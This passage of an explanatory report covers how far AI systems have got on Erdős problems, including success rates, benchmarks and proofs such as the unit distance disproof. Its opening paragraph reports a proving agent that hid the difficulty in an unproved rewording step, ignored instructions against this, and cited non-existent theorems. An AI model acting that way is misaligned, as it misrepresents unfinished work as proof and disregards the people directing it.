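When the agent failed, it often moved the whole difficulty into one unproved intermediate step that reworded the problem. Instructions not to do this had no effect. In other cases it relied on theorems that it presented as known but that do not exist. Lean rejects a proof with such gaps, so these failures cost money but didn't lead to false announcements.

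### Why the percentages differ

The results give several percentages close to Tao's.

| Count | Percentage | What it measures |
|---|---|---|
| 13 of 700 | 1.9% | Aletheia's correct answers to the intended question, new or old |
| 5 of 700 | 0.7% | Aletheia's apparently new solutions, including partial ones |
| 2 of 700 | 0.3% | Aletheia's apparently new solutions to whole problems |
| 9 of 353 | 2.5% | Lean statements that AlphaProof Nexus proved, including parts and variants |

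The tests differ too much for these figures to be averaged, or for the rise from 0.7 to 2.5 per cent to be read as progress. The 13 includes solutions that were already in print, whereas the nine are supposed to be new. The 700 are problems, while the 353 are statements of problems that volunteers had chosen to write in Lean. Some of the 700 had already been solved, but nobody knows how many. The effort also differed, as AlphaProof Nexus could work on one statement for thousands of rounds. Jiang, Liang and colleagues (2026) argue in *From Solvers to Research*, a survey that Tao co-wrote, that a benchmark score needs a stable set of statements, a full account of the outcomes and a declared budget. The public log does not meet that standard, and the two DeepMind studies meet it in different ways.

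The choice of problems affects the success rate at least as much. Tsoukalas and colleagues also ran their agent on 492 conjectures from the Online Encyclopedia of Integer Sequences, a reference work on number patterns. The same agent proved 44 of them, or 8.9 per cent, more than triple its rate on the Erdős problems.

At the end of January 2026, Feng and colleagues counted eight problems that AI had solved autonomously and three more it had solved in part. The total of 11 is within the 6 to 12 that Tao's estimate implies, but it doesn't confirm a prediction, because most of those solutions existed when he gave his estimate. One of the eight was problem 281, for which readers had already found a precedent. Six of the eight solutions came from outside the Aletheia project, so a single run of one system had missed problems that other tools solved within weeks.

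### How well the data support Tao's claims

Tao's claim that the list contains many easy, neglected problems has the strongest support. Bloom's account of problem 124, the expert grading of Aletheia's solutions and the repeated discovery of old proofs all support it. Scientific American reported in early 2026 that AI had helped move about 100 problems to "solved", mostly by searching the literature.

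The data also support his claim that AI's successes came mainly from this part of the list, with some exceptions. Problem 12 dates from 1970 and asks how dense an infinite set of whole numbers can be if no member divides the sum of two larger ones. At least three papers on it had appeared before AlphaProof Nexus settled two of its parts. Mathematicians had also published work on questions closely related to Problem 1051. Tao had allowed for a few such cases, and both problems are far less famous than the ones at the core of the list.

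Tao's figure of one or two per cent is best treated as a rough estimate of the success rate of that winter's AI tools. Every test on Erdős problems found a success rate in the low single digits or below, so a list of successes is misleading without the failures. The tests can't establish an exact rate, and they provide little evidence about later models.

AlphaProof Nexus did not solve the typical problem, failing on 344 of its 353 statements despite a large budget. In a follow-up experiment, Tsoukalas and colleagues ran a much simpler agent 100 times on each of the nine statements that the full agent had solved, and it solved all nine. If every statement had been equally hard, with a 2.5 per cent chance of being solved per run of the full agent, and ten attempts by the simpler agent were worth one such run, the simpler agent would have had only about a 22 per cent chance of solving any given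 one of the nine and almost no chance of solving them all. The nine were therefore very likely much easier for AI than most of the others.

Tsoukalas and colleagues wrote that "even most Erdős problems remain out of reach". Their agent had to write every proof in Lean, whose library lacks much of modern mathematics, so it may have failed on some problems it could have solved in ordinary prose. On 20 May 2026, the same week their paper appeared, OpenAI announced that an AI system had disproved Erdős's unit distance conjecture, one of the famous problems on the list.

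## Has AI since solved hard, well-studied Erdős problems?

In spring 2026, AI systems began to solve Erdős problems that specialists had worked on for decades. These problems include the unit distance problem and problem 1, which is probably the oldest on the list.

### Problem 1196

Liam Price, who studied some mathematics at college but left before finishing, started trying Erdős problems on chatbots with his friend Kevin Barreto in December 2025. According to Quanta Magazine, he would ask one chatbot for a solution, have a fresh copy check it, and repeat until the answer looked sound. Scientific American's *An amateur just solved a 60-year-old math problem* reports that he needed only one prompt to GPT-5.4 Pro for problem 1196.

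The problem is about primitive sets, which are sets of whole numbers, such as 2, 5, 9 and 21, in which no member divides another. Erdős proved in 1935 that the sum of 1/(*a* log *a*) over all members *a* of a primitive set can never exceed a fixed limit. Problem 1196 asks whether this limit falls to 1, or only slightly more, when all the members are very large.

GPT-5.4 Pro treated factorisation as a random process, as heise online's *Creative solution* outlines. The process starts with a huge number and repeatedly divides it by one of its prime or prime-power factors, chosen at random, until only 1 is left. From 12, for example, it can move to 6, 4 or 3, and the proof's weights make the chances about 28, 44 and 28 per cent. Each number on such a path divides all the earlier ones, so the path can meet a primitive set at most once. The chances of visiting the different members of the set therefore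 add up to at most 1. For a suitable starting point, the chance of visiting a large number *a* is very close to 1/(*a* log *a*), so the total in the problem can't be much more than 1 either.

Processes like this, in which the next step depends only on the current position, are called Markov chains. Tao commented on Bloom's site that the proof showed a closer connection between Markov chains and how whole numbers break up into primes than the literature had made explicit. Price says he doesn't know enough mathematics to check such a proof, but Barreto helped him find people who could. In May the two published a paper on the result with Tao, Jared Duker Lichtman of Stanford University and others.

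In January, Tao had described the typical solution by AI alone as a short proof that follows a standard technique. The proof of problem 1196 is short, but its technique was apparently new for problems of this kind, and Scientific American reports that the question had eluded some prominent mathematicians.

### The unit distance problem

Number 90 on Bloom's list is much more famous. The problem is to find the largest possible number of pairs exactly one unit apart among *n* points in a plane. Points spaced one unit apart along a line give *n* − 1 pairs, and a square grid with unit spacing gives nearly 2*n*. A large grid with spacing 1/5 gives close to 6*n*, because each point away from the edge has 12 others at distance 1 (5² equals both 5² + 0² and 3² + 4²). Other spacings give even more pairs, but the number of pairs per point grows extremely slowly as *n* increases.

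Erdős conjectured in 1946 that no arrangement could do substantially better. More exactly, he conjectured that for any fixed ε > 0, the number of pairs stays below *n* to the power 1 + ε once *n* is large enough. Most mathematicians who looked at the conjecture thought it was true and tried to prove it, according to the Mathematical Association of America's article *AI solves an 80 year old Erdős problem*.

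The OpenAI model found a counterexample using a different kind of grid. Each point of a square grid corresponds to a complex number *a* + *bi*, where *a* and *b* are whole numbers. The 12 neighbours then come from numbers such as (3 + 4*i*)/5, which have absolute value 1. Algebraic number theory studies larger number systems that also include roots of other polynomial equations. Some of these systems contain many more numbers of absolute value 1. Such a system behaves like a grid in many dimensions, but its members are still complex numbers, so a well-chosen part of it gives a set of points in the plane with unusually many unit distances.

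The improvement is tiny. MAA gives ε as about 6.24 × 10⁻³⁸, so *n* would need roughly 5 × 10³⁶ digits before the extra factor reached 2. It still disproves the conjecture, which ruled out every fixed ε. Human mathematicians greatly improved the result within weeks.

OpenAI released the proof with a companion paper in which nine leading mathematicians assessed it. Quanta Magazine quotes one of them, Tim Gowers, as saying he would have recommended it to the *Annals of Mathematics*, one of the field's most selective journals, "without any hesitation", and that no earlier AI-generated proof "has come close to that". Another, Jacob Tsimerman, who announced in July that he was joining OpenAI, called it "a really impressive piece of work". The proof's influence on other research is evidence that doesn't depend on anyone's praise. Four mathematicians, including Bloom, used related techniques to disprove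 a version of another long-standing Erdős conjecture, about the sums and products of sets of real numbers.

### The results of August, and Bloom's verdict

On 1 August, OpenAI announced that an internal version of Astra, its next major model, had produced results on ten more problems in mathematics and theoretical computer science, including three of Erdős's. SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI’s Astra solves 10 long-open math problems and publishes the proofs* (2026) reports that the problems had been open for at least a decade and that OpenAI published Lean proofs of all ten results. None of the proofs contains a "sorry", Lean's marker for a missing step, so they establish that the formal statements are true. They don't show how much of each argument is new.

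OpenAI said that each solution cost less than $2,000. Willison (2026), a programmer and AI blogger, pointed out that the company hadn't said how many problems it had spent $2,000 on without success. Noam Brown, a researcher at OpenAI, acknowledged that it had failed to solve other major problems, but the company did not disclose how many, according to eWeek's *OpenAI’s New Astra Model Made 10 Math Advances*. The August results therefore had the reporting bias that Tao complained about in January, even though the problems were harder.

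Bloom had previously criticised the use of his list as a benchmark. In a paper with Tom Adamczewski of the research organisation Epoch AI that summer, he repeated that many of the problems AI had solved were obscure, and that people had forgotten them until his website made them popular. Their solutions were straightforward modifications of well-known techniques. But Adamczewski and Bloom call the AI solutions of problems 90, 146 and 183 "a watershed moment". These three were famous in their fields and the subject of numerous papers and partial results.

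Problems 146 and 183 are both about networks. In 183, every pair of *n* points is joined by a line, and each line has one of *k* colours. If there are enough points, some triangle must have three sides of the same colour. The smallest number of points that guarantees this is 6 for two colours and 17 for three, and the problem is to find how quickly that number grows as *k* increases. Problem 146, a conjecture of Erdős and Miklós Simonovits, is about the largest number of lines that a network of *n* points can have without containing a given smaller network.

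### Choosing hard problems in advance

Once AI has solved a problem, even a famous one, sceptics can call it easy and argue that everyone had missed a simple answer. Sometimes they will be right. Bloom's verdict on the three problems could be biased in the other direction, because he singled them out after AI had solved them. An expert could avoid both kinds of hindsight by choosing hard problems before anyone knows which of them AI can solve.

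Bloom and Adamczewski did this with FrontierMath Erdős, a benchmark that Epoch AI released on 1 September 2026. Bloom picked the problems he thought most difficult and interesting from those then listed as open. He required that a human solution to each would deserve a paper in a high-level journal. The benchmark contains 68 conjectures from 65 problems, since a few problems supply more than one. Bloom admits that the choice is subjective and favours his own interests. Seven of the problems concern Sidon sets, sets of numbers in which no two pairs have the same sum.

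Each AI model gets one attempt at each conjecture, with a limit of $300 and 72 hours. It has no internet access, but can search an offline collection of 476,000 mathematics papers from 2022 or earlier. It must prove or disprove the conjecture in Lean. A separate program then checks that the theorem it proved is exactly the one in the benchmark and that the proof adds no axioms.

A pre-release version of GPT-6 Astra solved two of the 68 problems, numbers 74 and 126. OpenAI's earlier models GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 and Fable 5.1 solved none. Epoch AI then ran Astra many more times, often with larger budgets, and the model solved three more. The compute for all the attempts cost over $220,000, compared with about $20,000 for the benchmark run.

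| Problem | Question | Answer | Successful attempts | Cost of each success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | If all the sums one can form from *n* whole numbers differ, must the largest number be at least some fixed fraction of 2ⁿ? | No | 2 of 4 | $405 and $1,384 |
| 74 | Can a network need infinitely many colours, with no line joining points of the same colour, if every finite part is as close as one likes to needing only two? | No | 6 of 6 | $47 to $271 |
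| 126 | Do the sums of pairs from *n* whole numbers always have far more than log *n* different prime factors between them? | Yes | 4 of 4 | $154 to $249 |
| 548 | Does every network with *n* points and more than (*k* − 2)*n*/2 lines contain every tree with *k* points? | Yes | 1 of 3 | $363 |
| 571 | For every fraction α from 1 up to 2, is there a two-colourable network that others can avoid only if their number of lines grows no faster than about *n* to the power α? | Yes | 1 of 3 | $617 |

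Problem 1 dates from 1931, when Erdős was 18, and he called it "perhaps my first serious problem". It concerns sets of positive whole numbers in which every selection has a different sum. The numbers 1, 2 and 4 form such a set, because their eight possible sums, counting 0 for choosing none of them, are all different. The numbers 1, 2 and 3 do not, because 1 + 2 = 3. Starting at 1 and doubling always works, and gives *n* numbers of which the largest is half of 2ⁿ. The largest number can sometimes be slightly smaller. For example, 3, 5, 6 and 7 have 16 different sums, while doubling would require 1, 2, 4 and 8. Erdős asked whether the largest of *n* such numbers must always be at least some fixed fraction of 2ⁿ.

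The 2ⁿ different sums have to fit between 0 and *n* times the largest number, so the largest number must be at least roughly 2ⁿ/*n*. Erdős and Leo Moser raised this bound to the order of 2ⁿ/√*n*. In 1998, Tom Bohman found sets whose largest number is only about 22 per cent of 2ⁿ. Astra proved that this percentage can be as small as one likes, which disproves Erdős's conjecture. Its proof builds the sets from a sequence of matrices (square tables of numbers), but doesn't give the set size needed to get below a given percentage. Bloom found the argument more natural when he recast it in terms of lattices, which are regular grids of points in many dimensions.

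The proof for problem 548 best illustrates the trouble with hindsight. For a network with *n* points and *m* lines, the proof counts the points joined by a line to the first point in each possible ordering, then adds up the counts. The total is 2*m* × (*n* − 1)!. An inductive argument shows that if the network does not contain a particular tree (a connected network without loops) with *k* points, this total is at most (*k* − 2) × *n*!. Dividing both by (*n* − 1)! shows that 2*m* is at most (*k* − 2)*n*, so any network with more than (*k* − 2)*n*/2 lines must contain the tree.

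The problem was well studied, though someone who saw only this argument might well call it easy. Erdős and Vera Sós posed it in 1962, and mathematicians had proved many special cases without finding the general proof. A published collection of Erdős's problems on graphs describes it as "one of the most tantalizing" in its field. Bloom put it on his list while it was still open.

Success in these attempts again depended much more on the problem than on luck, as it had with the nine statements that AlphaProof Nexus proved. Astra solved problems 74 and 126 every time, whereas Adamczewski and Bloom report 172 failed attempts at 56 of the other problems. But an expert had chosen the problems in this test for their difficulty, so the problems that are easy for AI are no longer just those that mathematicians have neglected.

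The scores may understate what the models can do, because writing a proof in Lean can be harder than finding it. OpenAI's proof about unit distances takes 18 pages of ordinary mathematics, but Epoch AI reports that the Lean version took 1.2 million lines, mainly because Lean's library lacked a deep theorem that the proof uses. A model with a $300 budget could have found that proof and still scored nothing because it couldn't finish the Lean version.

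Epoch AI reports that humans or AI had solved 17 of the 68 problems on the list by 29 October. Many of the solutions came from OpenAI's 6 October release of results on 372 open problems from across mathematics. According to OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*, each result took an average of about three hours of ChatGPT Pro compute.

This time OpenAI also said how many problems it had tried. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) gives the number as about 4,000, which makes the success rate roughly 9 per cent. OpenAI describes 63 per cent of the 372 as fully solved, so the rate for complete solutions is about 6 per cent. These rates aren't directly comparable with Tao's one or two per cent, because most of the 4,000 were not Erdős problems and Leech and colleagues describe them all as major.

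AI has also solved larger problems outside Bloom's list. In *After Math*, De Toffoli and Duede (2026) discuss OpenAI's 8 September solution of the Navier–Stokes problem, one of the seven Millennium Prize Problems. Leech and colleagues describe a proof, in the October release, of a weaker form of the Riemann hypothesis, which excludes zeros from a quarter of the strip where they might have been.

### Tao's change of subject

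In his July lecture to the International Congress of Mathematicians, Tao moved on from the question of what AI could do. In *Mathematics in the Age of AI*, the essay based on the lecture, Tao (2026) still complains that most of the evidence has "not been gathered under controlled scientific conditions", and that companies often leave out the number of attempts, the cost and the amount of human help. But he then asks readers to assume, whether or not they believe it, that AI will soon manage a reasonable share of research tasks, and to consider what mathematicians want from research.

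The only test results he describes are from the First Proof contest. Its questions come from mathematicians who have solved them but not posted the answers online. In the second round, seven of the ten questions received an acceptable answer from at least one of four AI systems. In the third round, in October, the best system answered nine correctly, and every question received a correct answer from at least one system, according to First Proof (2026).

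Tao argues that solving problems used to be a good proxy for the other aims of mathematics. Someone who solved a hard problem usually also developed a technique, trained students in it and helped others understand the subject. AI can now produce solutions without any of this. He expects a change from "proof scarcity" to "proof abundance", in which proofs appear faster than people can check, explain and absorb them. He says Bloom's site already holds dozens of AI-generated proofs, a substantial number of which no expert has vouched for. In his view, a proof that no human can properly explain is incomplete even if Lean has verified it.

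By that standard, Astra's solution of problem 571 was still unfinished in September. Lean had accepted it, but Bloom considered it the most difficult of the five and expected mathematicians to need some time to work out how it relates to earlier research. Adamczewski and Bloom add that their benchmark tests only solving problems, not finding them. They quote the mathematician Daniel Litt, who says that in his work discovering the statements of crucial lemmas (intermediate results) is "often much more difficult than proving them".

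Some mathematicians have already changed what they work on. Noga Alon of Princeton University, who has solved dozens of Erdős problems, told Quanta Magazine that he had stopped trying to solve them because "there is no point anymore". Tao has also stepped back from the community around Bloom's site to do other work.

In the winter, Tao doubted that AI could solve a typical problem on the list, and in March he wanted mathematicians to create large classes of moderately hard problems for AI to work through. By September he was worried that good problems might become scarce. In a passage that Willison (2026) quoted on 9 September, he wrote that people were now mining fruitful open problems "in a non-renewable fashion". He added that even a rumour that someone is working on a problem can set off a huge AI-powered effort to solve it before the original project has reached its potential. Mathematicians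 may then stop sharing promising ideas, which he thought would do serious long-term damage to the field.
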